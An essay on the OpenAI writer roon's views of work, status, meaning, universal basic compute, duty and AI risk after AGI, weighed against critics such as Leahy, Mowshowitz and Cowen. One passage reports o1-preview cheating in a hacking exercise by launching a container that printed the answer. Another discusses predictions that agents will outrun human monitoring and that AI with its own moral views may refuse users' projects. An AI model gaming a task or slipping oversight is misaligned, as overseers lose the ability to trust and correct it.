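# roon on meaning, work and human purpose after AGI

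## Who roon is and how he writes about life after AGI

roon is the pseudonym of a writer on artificial intelligence who belongs to the technical staff of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He posts on Twitter (now X) as @tszzl and now and then publishes a longer essay. Most of his writing concerns AI itself and the people who build it. Some of it concerns what comes afterwards: how people will live once machines are better than they are at most things, and what they will then find to value or even to worship. He has not set those views out in one place. They lie scattered over several years of posts, some of them jokes and some since deleted, with a handful of essays and interviews among them.

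roon became known for a joke he started in late 2021, which sorted people into "shape rotators", who are good at spatial and mathematical thinking, and "wordcels", who are good with language. The joke spread through the technology industry. Know Your Meme's *Wordcel / Shape Rotator / Mathcel* quotes his essay of 3 February 2022, "A Song of Shapes and Words", in which he described his claim to fame as "a memetic repackaging of funny cognitive patterns" that had stirred up a tribalism nobody knew was missing. The joke was about which kind of mind deserves more respect, a subject he has continued to write about.

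By early 2024 roon had hundreds of thousands of readers, according to Connor Leahy, the founder of the AI company Conjecture and one of his sharper critics. His site, roonscape.ai, has the tagline "gonzo journalism in the age of AGI", and Xiao's *Action-driven Intelligence* recommends it under that description. Gonzo journalists take part in the events they report on, and the term fits roon, who works at OpenAI and writes about the AI industry.

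In 2023 roon gave a long interview to the podcast Infinite Loops, which billed him as "AI researcher, memelord extraordinaire, and techno-optimist". The topics ranged from eight possible AGI futures to the merits of the film *Tenet* and roon as emperor of the world. A year later he gave another long interview on Doom Debates, whose host, Liron Shapira, thinks AI is quite likely to end in catastrophe. Nathan Labenz later rebroadcast it on his own podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, as *roon's Heroic Duty*. When Shapira asked what his quest was, roon said he wanted to document the period and be "a narrative voice" for it, because two years earlier nobody had been describing the ambition of the AI industry in the right language. He named Michael Lewis, who writes narrative books about finance, as an inspiration.

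### The terms

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, so the same system could keep a firm's accounts and draft its contracts. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In the tests Shapira put to roon, such a system would outdo Terence Tao at mathematics, Elon Musk at running companies and John Williams at scoring films. Post-scarcity is a condition in which machines make most goods so cheaply that people can live well without working. Status is a person's standing relative to others, so it can't rise for everyone at once. If every member of a chess club improves by the same amount, the club's ranking stays the same.

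roon himself uses the words for AI more loosely. Shapira proposed to call a system AGI when a single agent could outcompete most people at most economic activities. roon disliked that, because it takes in physical work, and he thought robots with general abilities were still two or three years off. Leave the robots out, he said, and one could "very plausibly argue" that the models of late 2024 were generally intelligent already. He was just as relaxed about superintelligence. AlphaZero, the game-playing program from DeepMind, counted "in some sense", since no human will ever beat it at Go again.

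So readers have to work out carefully which world he means when he writes about life after AGI. An AI that can do any desk job but cannot lift a patient or mend a pipe would leave many people employed and would not bring post-scarcity. He also expects AI to gain abilities unevenly. In the same interview, he was sure that AI would match Tao at solving a problem a colleague brings to the office, and said he would be surprised if it could not write great film scores within five or ten years. He was less sure that it could match Musk, arguing that founding a lasting company takes taste, which a model cannot learn by trial and error because nobody gets to build trillion-dollar companies repeatedly for practice.

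### Income, status and meaning

His posts about this future often mix three questions: how people will get an income when employers no longer need them, what will give them status, and what will make their lives worth living.

Suppose a woman composes film music for a living, software learns to do it just as well for almost nothing, and the state pays every citizen as much as she used to earn. Her income is safe, but her status isn't, because directors have stopped competing for her and a payment everyone receives doesn't set her apart. It's still unclear whether she will find her days worth living. She may discover that she loved composing and is glad to be rid of the studios, or that the music mattered to her because somebody was waiting for it. Without the state payment, she could instead have status and perhaps a purpose but be unable to cover the rent, if other composers admired her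 late work but nobody paid for it.

roon has given a historical version of the same point. Anxiety used to be useful, he wrote to Leahy on 7 March 2024, because it made a family see to it that the harvest would last the winter. Now people suffer it over their next promotion, or over talking to girls. He had no figures for this, and a promotion brings money as well as rank. But if he is even roughly right, a very large rise in wealth dealt with the worry about food and left people worrying about how they compare. That is a poor omen for anyone who expects post-scarcity to settle the matter by itself.

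He was franker about status in the Doom Debates interview. When Shapira asked what excited him about working on AI, roon called the usual answer, that automation will raise GDP, true but "super boring". He thought people who say it mean something like advancing "the frontier of human greatness". His example was polio. Wiping it out removed an immeasurable amount of suffering, and it is also "a pretty cool thing to say" that you were the one who did it. AI would separate the relief of suffering from the credit for achieving it. If a machine eradicated the next disease, people would get all of the relief, but nobody could say they had done it, except perhaps those who built or owned the machine.

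Elsewhere he mixes the questions together. *roon (@tszzl)*, a machine-made analysis of his posts from the spring of 2026, lists one from 25 April in which people give up using computers and all go to the park. The post describes free time but not how people would pay for it. Eight days later he posted about universal basic compute, the idea that everyone receives a share of computing power, and so of AI labour, instead of or besides money. He presented it as an outlet for thymos, the Greek word for the part of the soul that wants recognition and will fight for it. But a share of computing power is a kind of income, whereas thymos is about status, and giving everyone an equal share would not raise anyone's status above anyone else's. People would have to compete for recognition through what they did with their shares, and some of them would lose.

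### What one post can show

roon writes in aphorisms and is often ironic, so a single post is weak evidence that he would defend its literal meaning a month later. He once complained that readers always take his vague tweets to be about AGI when they are about love. He also does not speak for OpenAI, so his posts are no evidence of the company's policy.

He also deletes posts. After critics shared screenshots of a post in early 2024, he explained that he would never tweet a secret and that he takes posts down when "miscommunication risk is high". By that account, a deletion does not mean that he leaked something, nor does it necessarily mean that he changed his mind. Deletions do skew the record, because the deleted posts that survive are the ones people screenshotted, mostly to argue with them.

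The same quarrel, over whether anybody could still stop AGI, shows that roon's tone can be misleading. Leahy wrote him a very long rebuke, and roon shared it with the comment that Leahy "kinda cooked my ass". When Shapira praised him in the interview for this apparent concession, roon said that he had been "partly being theatric" and that both of them had made good points. He didn't fully stand by his own side of the thread either. He said that he was young and his philosophy of life was still "plastic", so neither his argument nor his concession was a settled position.

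The same caution applies to roon's numbers. Shapira pressed him for his "p(doom)", the probability he gives to an AI catastrophe, having defined doom as the loss of most of the value in human life. roon was reluctant to name a figure and predicted that within a week he would regret any he gave. When pushed, he said below 10%, then that it depended on the day, then that total destruction of value was probably under 1%. Introducing the rebroadcast, Labenz described this as a chance of human *extinction* below 1%, which is a different claim. Late in the conversation, roon said he had left out outcomes such as a military dictatorship run on AI, or one group of AIs whose values dominate for a very long time. People would survive in those futures, but life would go badly, so his low figure is not a forecast that life after AGI will be good.

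### An insider with a stake

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and believes that people can and should steer its course, disagrees with roon about a lot, but in 2024 he called him one of the few candidates for a "Worthy Opponent" on AI development and the risk of extinction. His reasons were that roon thinks, clearly prefers good things to bad ones, takes up the actual questions where others deny them or hide, and is willing to call idiots idiots. Mowshowitz respected the way roon argues more than the arguments themselves, some of which he found good, some bad and many absurd.

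Part of the attention comes from his job, which lets roon see frontier models up close. He told Shapira how o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, had cheated in a hacking exercise by setting up a software container with a command to print the answer, and he stopped partway through the story to work out which details were public. He found the trick "really lifelike". He said one was almost proud of the model while wishing it would not do such things, and he repeated a comparison from his Twitter replies, that it was like having a child. His account is useful evidence of how such a system behaves, though it comes from someone fond of the model.

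His stake in the outcome is partly commercial, because OpenAI sells the systems whose effects on work he describes, and a forecast that people will be happy without jobs suits the company. I would not treat the money as the main consideration, though.

 

Roon told Shapira that the important goal was for "the good guys" to build strong AI first, though he admitted this sounded like a cliché. Anyone who believes that has a reason to think well of the laboratory they work for. Labenz said he is always suspicious of an analysis that starts by sorting people into good guys and bad guys, and he worried about a "main character mindset" among those who build these systems. Roon also has a stake as a writer, because he has set out to chronicle a saga and would be disappointed if the events he is living through turned out to be minor.

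Outsiders cannot check some of what roon knows. In 2024 he wrote that whenever a deployment had worried him he had gone to OpenAI's leadership, and that each time he had been "wrong to worry". He did not say what the worries were, so readers have to trust an employee's reassurance. His remarks that go against OpenAI's interests deserve more weight. He told Shapira, for example, that he would "obviously" sign the public statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and that it would be incoherent to expect a technology to change everything and carry no such risk.

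### The main texts in order

The dates of "AGI Futures", "Eclipse" and the posts of 2026 come from *roon (@tszzl)*.

- 3 February 2022: "A Song of Shapes and Words", essay
- May 2023: "AGI Futures", essay
- 9 November 2023: interview on Infinite Loops, which Infinite Loops (2025) reissued on 4 September 2025
- Early 2024, with a late reply on 7 March: exchange with Connor Leahy on Twitter
- April 2024: "Eclipse", essay
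- 28 December 2024: The Cognitive Revolution's *roon's Heroic Duty* (2024), the rebroadcast of the Doom Debates interview
- 25 April 2026: post about going to the park
- 3 May 2026: posts on universal basic compute and on Anthropic, the rival laboratory that makes Claude

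## What people lose when machines do the work

In the spring and summer of 2026, roon wrote about three things people stand to lose to machines: operating computers, being good at analysis, and deciding what gets done. He was cheerful about the first. "Human use of computers will be over", he posted on 25 April, and "we can all go to the park".

The day before, he had described how this would happen. For a brief period people would be able to watch their AIs "bumble around" on a computer, clicking on things at about human speed, but soon the AIs would work too fast for anyone to monitor. *@tszzl (roon)*, a second machine-made analysis of his posts from that spring, includes his follow-up, in which he compared today's users to people "manually operating Gutenberg presses" just before printers arrive that produce more books than anyone can inspect. So people who spend their free afternoon in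 the park lose the ability to check what their AIs are doing at the desk.

Programmers are already losing their understanding of the code they submit. The Decoder's *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy"* reports that roon says he doesn't "write code anymore" and predicts that many developers will soon admit they no longer fully understand their code. He expected this to cause failures that are harder to debug, though he thought people would eventually fix them. In a summer 2025 developer survey that The Decoder also cites, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, while only 33% trusted the code. roon works for a company that sells a coding agent, so he probably relies on AI for coding more than most programmers do.

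However, he didn't spend the saved time outdoors. On 30 April he noticed people walking around with their laptops slightly open so their agents would keep running. On 4 May, nine days after the park post, he wrote that automating the computer had made it more fun and made it "harder to go outside".

The economist Tyler Cowen has an explanation for this, though he was not replying to roon. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk to Google DeepMind on 8 July, Cowen (2026) said that AI had made him busier. When an hour of work achieves more, people give up more by taking an hour off, and anyone who waits to learn the new tools falls behind those who don't. Economists call this a substitution effect. It lasts only as long as a person's effort adds something, so it explains the laptops better than it predicts what people will do once machines can do the work without them.

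### Talent and rank

On 16 June roon wrote that people are "massively outclassed" in analytical thinking. Seven weeks earlier he had been less impressed, describing a "spiky superintelligence" that gave superhuman pattern recognition and analysis, followed by "10 hours of the silliest looping mistakes". The two posts are compatible, because a system can beat the best analysts at analysis and still need somebody to notice when it is stuck in a loop. For a while, an analyst might keep a job as a supervisor after losing the part of the work that people admired.

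Machines have been better than people at Go for years, and Go players still rank themselves against one another. But nobody hired Go players to get the best available move, whereas people hire analysts to get the right answer, so they have much less reason to care who is the best human at finding it.

roon had thought about how talents gain and lose prestige well before this. His 2022 essay "A Song of Shapes and Words" is partly a joke about cognitive tests, and he said in it that he would "weaponize any emotionally charged discourse for satire and engagement". It also contains a short history of status. Engineers produced much of human progress, he wrote in a passage that Know Your Meme quotes, but people rarely celebrated them before the Enlightenment. The Roman aqueducts are famous and their chief engineer is not. By 2022 the "stock" of such people was "climbing to the moon", the richest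 self-made men were nearly all engineers, computer scientists or physicists, and power was passing from smooth-talking advertising men to "the multi-armed bandits of Facebook Ads". A multi-armed bandit is an algorithm that tries several options and shifts towards whichever works best.

Writers and other verbal people, by contrast, were losing status. roon described cultural journalists whose incomes and prestige were falling while strangers on the internet told them to "learn to code". Vice quotes his harsher verdict that a few verbally gifted people become "presidents, poets, priests", while most, in what he called "the central tragedy of the wordcel", will produce little value and leave scholarship that everyone forgets.

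The essay argues that the prestige of a talent depends on its time. Aqueduct builders and search-engine founders had similar gifts, but only the founders got rich and famous from them. In 2022 roon credited the algorithms to the "mathematical wizards" who design and run them, so in his telling automation raised the engineers' standing. He did not predict that machines would take over their talent too. Going by his 2026 posts, journalists who were told to learn to code would now be learning a skill that roon himself has stopped using.

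### Who gives the direction

On 6 July roon wrote that "tool AI" loses to systems that see themselves as moral agents. A tool AI does what its user directs without judging whether the task is good. Roon quoted Henry David Thoreau and the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who both worried about people serving their machines. Thoreau complained in *Walden* that men had become the tools of their tools.

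This is a prediction about what competition will produce, whether or not anyone likes the result. His April posts suggest one argument for it, though he does not lay it out this way. If agents work too fast for people to monitor, users must either slow them down to give instructions or let them make choices alone. A system that makes choices alone needs some sense of what to refuse. Firms that trust such systems finish sooner, and other firms copy them or go out of business.

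The argument doesn't show that people would stop giving direction. Accountants refuse on conscience to falsify the books, yet their clients still decide which business to run. An AI could likewise see itself as a moral agent while people choose its projects. For people to stop giving direction, they would also have to stop choosing the ends, either because the system chooses better or because it persuades them to. roon does worry about such persuasion, and on 10 April he advised people to do "small reps now disagreeing with the proto AGIs" before the "super persuaders" arrive.

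His employer had recently said that it wanted something else. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that in June 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief researcher, backed away from the goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and wrote of people and machines working in "tandem". They also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. If roon's post is right about what wins, a company that prefers to keep people working with machines will have trouble doing so while its rivals drop the people, and the international body becomes the more important of the two proposals.

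### Who gets the money

One of the most popular replies to the park post was that not everyone owns enough stock to stop working. roon's economic posts from the same month may explain why this troubled him less than it did his readers. On 18 April he wrote that AI labs would capture only "tiny %s" of the revolution's value. He argued that intelligence "does not seem to have monopolistic effects", because many people know how to build it and several competing firms are giving away as much of it as they can.

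Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Roon* (2026) reproduces a longer version of the argument. In it, roon wrote that Europeans discovered most early modern technology, yet it spread everywhere within a few centuries, and better communications have made each later technology spread faster. AI should speed up this spread again because it can explain itself and help people build it. From this, roon concluded that the ability to train powerful models becomes a commodity and the public captures "almost all of the benefits of superintelligence". Cowen, who posted the passage with evident approval, added that looser limits on the supply of energy and land would let the benefits spread further.

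The history is less comforting than roon makes it sound, since a few centuries is a long time to wait and some countries spent them poor or under foreign rule. His word "benefits" also covers both income and what economists call consumer surplus, the gap between what a thing is worth to the buyer and what she pays for it. On 1 May he told a reader that anyone with "$20 to your name" has a system that touches superintelligence. If someone pays that $20 and gets legal advice that used to cost $2,000, she gains $1,980 in consumer surplus, but she can't pay rent with it. Cheap advice doesn't lower the price of land either, so the public could capture almost all the benefits of AI while a person without shares or wages still had no money for rent.

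On 28 April, roon called robot taxes "abhorrent even in principle" and wrote that governments should tax capital income instead, where "the monopolies or bottlenecks appear". For example, a bakery that uses robots might compete with fifty others that use the same ones, and so barely cover its costs, while the owner of the only power line into town charges them all whatever he likes. A robot tax would make bread more expensive and take nothing from the owner of the power line, whereas a tax on capital income would take much more from him than from the bakery.

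OpenAI had just raised both ideas in a policy paper of April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the company proposed moving the tax base from payrolls towards corporate income and capital gains, and also raised the possibility of taxing automated labour. So roon agreed with his employer on the first idea and found the second abhorrent. In March, the investor Vinod Khosla had made a related proposal to tax income from work and investments at the same rate and use the proceeds to exempt everyone earning under $100,000 from federal income tax. He thought the revenue would cover the exemption because, by his estimate, people earning more than $10 million a year pay 40% of all capital gains taxes.

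An exemption from income tax doesn't help someone who has lost her income, so a government would have to pay the revenue out, and roon doesn't say in his posts on tax who would receive it. His tax plan is also hard to reconcile with his prediction that the public will capture almost all of the value. If competition limits the labs to tiny percentages, taxing their profits would raise little. The plan would raise a lot only if large profits went to others, perhaps the owners of chips, power or land, and then the public would not have captured almost everything.

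### Universal basic compute

roon came closest to a plan for distribution on 3 May, when he posted that universal basic compute would be "the enfranchisement that creates the politics of the future". People would "band together their timeslices of superintelligence" to fight great ideological battles, and this would be "the outlet for thymos", their wish for recognition. *roon (@tszzl)* treats the post as his response to the people who said they had no stock. That is a guess. The post mentions neither stock nor wages, and it reads more naturally as an answer to a different worry, about what people will do with their ambition when nobody needs them.

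He didn't say how this would work. Presumably everyone would receive a slice of computing time too small to do much alone, and a church, a trade union or a campaign to save a wetland would pool its members' slices and use the AI labour to draft bills, sue, research and persuade. The word "enfranchisement" likens the slice to a vote, but the slice would do more than a vote, because people could use it every day and for causes that no party has put on the ballot.

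A serious reason to give people a slice of compute is that it would restore some of the power they may lose to automation. In *Introducing AI Futures*, OpenAI warns that a state may stop needing its people as police officers or taxpayers once machines can do the policing and data centres supply the revenue. Rulers would then have less reason to bargain with the public, which might have "only a small seat at the negotiating table".

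Workers, however, had leverage because they could withhold their labour. Citizens would receive compute from whoever runs the data centres, and the provider could cut it off. Altman made a proposal similar to roon's in 2026, when he said he believed in universal basic income less than he once had and suggested "collective ownership", perhaps in compute or in equities. The newsletter writer Weeks objects that relying on private models in this way risks replacing democratic citizenship with dependence on corporations, and argues that real redistribution takes legislation and progressive taxes. Her objection also applies to roon's version unless the law makes a person's share of compute as hard to take away as their vote.

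### An actuary without savings

A hypothetical fifty-year-old actuary rents her flat and owns no shares. Insurers used to send her the risks their own staff could not price, and her colleagues looked up to her for it. AI now prices those risks better than she does, and she receives the same amount of compute as everyone else.

Her income from the slice is whatever somebody will pay to use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country sets aside computing power that would rent for $500 billion a year and divides it among 250 million adults. Each slice is worth $2,000 a year. To give her $30,000, the country would have to set aside $7.5 trillion worth a year. Very rapid growth might make that possible, but the competition that roon expects among AI firms would also lower the rent she could charge. She could use the slice to keep pricing risks, but the insurers have their own AI. If she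 rents it out to pay for the flat, she has none left to contribute to the ideological battles.

Her old rank is gone whatever she does with her slice of compute, because every colleague now has the same analyst. Pooling the slices would create new ranks, since somebody has to lead the campaign for the wetland. The leader would probably be whoever is best at bringing people together, and in the 2022 essay roon expected the most gifted verbal types to be "natural leaders". Scanalyst's *"Wordcel" vs. "Shape Rotator"* quotes him describing shape rotators as drawn to things more than to people, which may well be why she became an actuary. The slices also wouldn't stay equal in practice, because anyone with capital could buy more compute, and her campaign could face an opponent who owns a data centre.

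Andrew Mayne, a novelist who used to work at OpenAI, has argued that people will keep preferring other people to machines. He is probably right about singers, nurses and bartenders. His argument offers less hope to an actuary, because insurers don't care who prices a risk as long as the price is right. She could move into work where customers want a human, but she would start at the bottom and compete with people who have been good with others all their lives.

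The slice might do most for her sense of purpose. She may care about the wetland, and a cause can give people purpose without raising their status. Much depends on what is left for her to do once the agents have written the briefs and made the calls. She could at least choose which side they work for. But if roon's July prediction is right, the strongest systems will have moral views of their own, and some may refuse to work for hers. A timeslice of such a system would be more like an afternoon of a colleague's time than a vote, because the colleague can refuse. roon wrote the two posts two months apart, and the prediction in the later one weakens the promise of the earlier one.

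### Busy lives and small ones

Cowen does not expect people to lack purpose any time soon. He expects them to be "drenched in meaning", because they will have to rebuild every institution around AI, from think tanks to Hollywood. He doubts they can do it quickly, since the United States needed 40 years to make the best use of electricity. He accepts that total leisure will rise eventually, but at 64 he predicts he will never see his share unless AI greatly extends his life.

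Cowen is blunter about status. He guesses that two-thirds of the well-schooled, rule-following London professionals who earn £1.5 million or more are "toast" within 20 to 25 years, meaning they will earn a smaller salary somewhere less glamorous. He also expects the returns to being an intellectual to fall, since AI already has more knowledge. In response, he has appeared in person about two and a half times as often since GPT-4 came out and written fewer books. This puts Mayne's argument into practice, but audiences already want to meet Cowen, and he admits that newcomers will find it harder to reach his position.

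None of this answers roon. Cowen rejects predictions of mass unemployment and is describing a transition in which most people still have jobs, whereas the park would come later, if at all.

Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, looks at life without work at its centre, though it is not a reply to roon. She discusses a prediction, made by the economist Alex Imas among others, that human relationships will be what remains when machines do everything else, and she is afraid it is right. Her evidence comes from groups that never drew their status from jobs. The courtiers of Louis XIV had wealth and the best theatre in Europe, but by the duc de Saint-Simon's account they spent their days on gossip and on who outranked whom. The upper-class women whom Susan Ostrander studied in a Midwestern city in the 1980s raised money for the opera and for hospitals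 without much caring whether it did any good. One told Ostrander that "it's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying".

Collier's third group was a poor community of working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End. Herbert Gans lived among them in 1957 and 1958, and found that they worked just enough to support evenings of talk with relatives and old friends. Their lives were warm, but they bullied boys who did too well at school and distrusted even outsiders who had lived on the same streets for years. In all three groups, a person's dignity came from belonging, so everyone watched everyone else's behaviour.

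Collier acknowledges that none of these societies was really without work. The West Enders had jobs, the Midwestern women had husbands with jobs, and the courtiers inherited centuries of feudal custom. But her cases are still relevant to the actuary. An outsider can earn a professional reputation by being right, but one of Ostrander's women still called herself an outsider twenty years after marrying into one of her city's oldest families.

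They also matter for pooled compute. When Boston decided to demolish the West End, its residents wanted to stay but repeatedly failed to organise, because they distrusted anyone who set himself up as a leader. They had no unions and no parent-teacher meetings. People who want to pool their timeslices will need organisations in which strangers trust one another, and work is one of the places where strangers have learned to do that.

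## Duty without anxiety about the outcome

In February 2024 roon told people who don't build AI to stop worrying about when AGI would arrive. He wrote on Twitter that little had to change for it to happen, so worrying about the date was "idle anxiety". They should be anxious about "stupid mortal things instead", such as whether their parents hated them or their wives loved them. He thought this should carry weight coming from someone at OpenAI. He, half his colleagues and Sam Altman "could drop dead and AGI would still happen", he wrote, and if he felt no control, "everyone else certainly shouldn't".

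Mowshowitz collected the argument that followed. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, replied that AGI requires hordes of expensive engineers and an unrestricted supply of the most complex hardware there is. A poster called Simeon said there were fewer than 200 irreplaceable people at the frontier and that any one of them could affect the timing. Tolga Bilge, another critic, granted that a less responsible company would take OpenAI's place if it stopped, and concluded that governments had to step in.

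Bilge's reply is the strongest objection because it accepts roon's description of the race. roon inferred everyone's lack of control from his own, which doesn't follow. A city can clear a traffic jam by charging for the road, even though no single commuter can clear it by staying at home.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger, made a related point when he joked that God finds nothing funnier than letting ordinary mortals "gum up" the plans of false gods. He cited *The Lord of the Rings*, where the fate of the world depends on a few hobbits whom the powerful had overlooked. People who look powerless sometimes aren't, and they may not learn this until late.

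roon protested that he had only said it was better to be anxious about things within one's control. (Whether your wife loves you is only partly within your control, but one sees what he meant.) He added that political culture teaches people that "generalized anxiety is equivalent to civic duty". A commenter on Mowshowitz's *Read the Roon*, the copy of the exchange on the forum LessWrong, took this further. Anxious people, the commenter suggested, are signalling that their reactions matter to the fate of the world, and calling the anxiety a duty keeps them from noticing. That may be true of some of them, though calm can be a pose too.

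### The rule

Connor Leahy had thanked roon for saying it how it is, then called the attitude "cope" and blamed San Francisco, where in his view people give up their agency for a life without anxiety. He told a story, which he asked readers to treat as fictional, about researchers at a leading lab who believed their company's work would doom everyone. They drove into the desert and took a lot of acid. Afterwards they felt better and didn't have to confront the chief executive.

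roon replied with a creed that he considered both uncomplicated and ancient: "find your duty and do it without fretting about the outcome." He didn't set out an argument for this, but his posts support one along these lines:

1. Most people can't affect how AGI turns out.
2. Worry that a person can't act on does no good.
3. A good life consists in doing one's own duty.

It follows that most people should do their duty and leave AGI alone. roon based the first step on his view that the majority had "no insight into whether AGI is going to cause ruin", any more than they could foresee a gamma-ray burst. He later supported the second by saying that anxiety makes people less able to act. The third step nearly restates the rule, and he defended it mostly by example.

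The argument depends only on the weak claim that people shouldn't worry about what they can't change. In February roon had also made the stronger claim that nobody could change the outcome, but he mostly withdrew it when Leahy criticized it. "You, Connor, are obviously not powerless", he wrote, and neither were Leahy's students. He wasn't asking Leahy to relent "even a little". roon also acted as though he had some influence himself. Besides taking his worries to OpenAI's leadership, he had reminded people that research on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) was vital during the company's crisis of November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman.

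Mowshowitz likewise accepted the weak claim and rejected the strong one, and he suspected that roon could slow AGI down if he tried. Mowshowitz would also keep as much of the anxiety as a person needs to work out what to do and then do it.

Even the weak claim requires people to know whether they are powerless, and nobody tells them. PauseAI's members were bystanders until they joined, and a student who reads roon at twenty and decides that AGI is none of her business makes herself a bystander by that decision.

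### What Leahy objected to

In a much longer second reply, Leahy had no patience with a spirituality whose purpose is relief from suffering. He wrote that he wanted the world to "be good", rather than wanting to feel good about it. He added that plenty of things that make people feel better are very bad.

Leahy also thought that roon had handed over responsibility for his own mind. He wrote that roon's creed, by his own account, amounted to "I was just following orders", and that OpenAI's leaders could reassure roon so easily because he had already stopped judging for himself. He added that a morality of duty can justify anything, depending on which duty a person picks, and that someone who finds himself gleefully working on the most dangerous technology there is ought to ask where the duty came from.

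Leahy conceded that submission is the better choice for "99% of people in most scenarios", since most people who try to master such forces end badly. He and roon therefore roughly agreed about the public, and their disagreement was about roon himself. When a reader, Christian Keil, complained that Leahy had explained why roon's view would be bad if it were false but hadn't shown that it was false, Leahy accepted the point.

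roon answered again on 7 March. He agreed that it matters how the world is, and defended calm as a way to get things done. On obedience, he argued that committing to something is different from taking orders. Leahy must have weighed his alternatives before he founded Conjecture, but he didn't then ask himself every minute whether he should be doing something else. A man who has chosen a life partner doesn't reopen the matter whenever another girl walks by. But roon also thought it could be honourable to let "a trusted Other" define one's duty, if the Other is braver and sees further. That gives Leahy a good part of his case, because an employee who trusts his company's leaders in this way has let them do the judging.

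He had less to say about how to tell a good duty from a bad one. His example was Robert Oppenheimer, who had to build the atomic bomb despite the risks, since an Oppenheimer paralysed by doubt would have "ceded the bomb to the Germans". Mowshowitz pointed out that the Germans never came close to building one. The example is weaker still because the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. Mowshowitz agreed that people can't reopen the debate over a great work every day, but he wanted them to do so when circumstances change or they learn something important. He thought almost nothing should reopen the debate over a marriage, and he put building AGI at the other end of the scale.

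By late 2024 roon no longer fully stood by the thread. In the interview that The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast, he told Shapira he had meant that endless calculation about risk can be "debilitating", and that at some point a person has to accept a job as a duty and bring all his skill to it "without fear of outcome". His example was an ambitious research project, where nobody knows in advance whether it will work and a researcher who constantly worries about that will do it badly.

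This is sensible advice for a researcher who fears that his project will fail, as in roon's example, because that fear mostly gets in the way. Leahy was talking about the fear that the project will succeed and do harm, and a researcher who puts that fear aside loses his main reason to stop. Nathan Labenz, introducing the rebroadcast, saw OpenAI's young researchers as having adopted the "low anxiety process over outcomes worldview" of elite competitors. That worldview suits competitors such as tennis players, who risk only a match by thinking just about the next shot, but Labenz wanted to know what probability of doom these researchers were asking everyone else to accept.

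Shapira also asked whether roon had seen his life as a duty before the AI boom. roon answered "Absolutely not"; he had just been having fun. Yet he had told Leahy that he had been fulfilling his duty "long before the market rewarded me". Both can be true, since people often do their duty without calling it that. But if roon was having fun first and only later called it a duty, it is harder to dismiss Leahy's suspicion that he had picked something he wanted to do and then given it that name.

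### Arjuna's doubt

roon never named the scripture his rule resembles. On 7 March he used the word dharma, Sanskrit for duty or right conduct, and said that Arjuna must fight the Kauravas "because it is the right thing to do". Arjuna is the hero of the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture in which he loses heart before a battle against his own relatives. Krishna, his charioteer and a god in human form, persuades him to fight. A person has a right to the action, Krishna teaches, but never to its fruits, and should neither act for the sake of the fruits nor take refuge in doing nothing. roon's rule is nearly a paraphrase.

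Arjuna, however, dreads winning more than losing, because winning would mean killing his cousins and his teachers. Leahy wanted roon to have this same doubt, and Krishna needs far more than advice about anxiety to overcome it. He tells Arjuna that the soul can't be killed and that fighting is a warrior's proper duty. Later he says that he has already killed the enemy, so Arjuna will be only the instrument. This last argument is oddly close to roon's post of February 2024, in which AGI arrives no matter who drops dead.

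Mowshowitz, who said he had never read the Gita, found the reasoning highly suspicious, a mixture of authority, spirit, blame and the need to end the war. A believer can reply that Krishna is a god and knows how things will turn out. But engineers at an AI company have only their own judgement and their managers' to rely on, so they can't be certain that the harm isn't real.

### When a machine does the duty better

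Suppose a hospital pharmacist has spent twenty years checking prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, and regards this as her duty. AI now catches more of them than she does. Under roon's rule, she should do her duty without fretting about the outcome, but the rule doesn't specify what her duty is. If her duty is to check prescriptions, she should carry on by hand, and some patients will come to harm that the software would have prevented. If it is to keep patients safe, she should leave the checking to the software, and then she has almost nothing left to do to fulfill it.

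Krishna's answer in the Gita is that it is better to do one's own duty badly than another's well. That may be wise advice for a warrior tempted to become a hermit, but a hospital could not use it, because a pharmacist who followed it would put her own integrity ahead of the patient's health. roon's version from the interview helps her even less, because he described duty as the use of one's "maximal technical skill", and the machine has more technical skill than she does.

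Her other duties remain when the other person is owed something that must come from her. If her father is ill, a machine might watch over him more reliably than she can, but he wants his daughter to visit, and a machine can't do that for her. She also can't delegate the apology she owes a friend. When she owes only a result, a machine can provide it, even for family. If she used to drive her father to his appointments, a robot taxi can take him instead, unless the drive was when they talked.

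Some public duties could also last, but they need protection. A juror's duty is to judge a fellow citizen, and if software weighed evidence better, a country could choose whether to keep that duty for people.

roon's first post had pointed towards the duties that survive. When he told people to worry about their parents and their wives, he meant it as a distraction from AGI, but it is also fairly good advice for living after it. It doesn't replace everything, though. The pharmacist was useful to thousands of strangers, and her father is one man.

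### Whether anyone can slow it down

In 2024 roon did not think Leahy's power to act extended to stopping AI. He told Shapira that he didn't think a worldwide pause was possible, wise or not, even if PauseAI controlled every company in the Bay Area, because "it's too late". A little later he said it wasn't a good thing to do either. He did favour international monitoring and agreements never to build certain weapons, which he thought could fairly easily "shave some percents" off the risk of doom. But he said no international law was strong enough to halt AI, unless "some massively bad event" made people willing to consider it.

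On 20 April 2026 he was still against a pause, now because it would be "entirely squandered", according to *@tszzl (roon)*, the machine-made analysis of his posts. He argued that complex systems solve their problems by dealing with them as they arise. On this view, researchers who stop for six months have only the old models' faults to study. A poster called Nick, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, used to think much the same, and still thinks that a year's pause at GPT-2 would have changed nothing. He changed his mind about a pause now after he saw how much AI agents speed up the best alignment researchers. He wrote that six extra months with such help "might decide how this goes".

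Two days after the "squandered" post, roon said people should consider that catastrophes had been unlikely all along "for reasons they can't fully see". But he granted that the people who freak out are part of the system that makes catastrophe unlikely. This is in tension with his 2024 advice, because if he is right, their worry does some good, and a public that followed that advice would be a little less safe.

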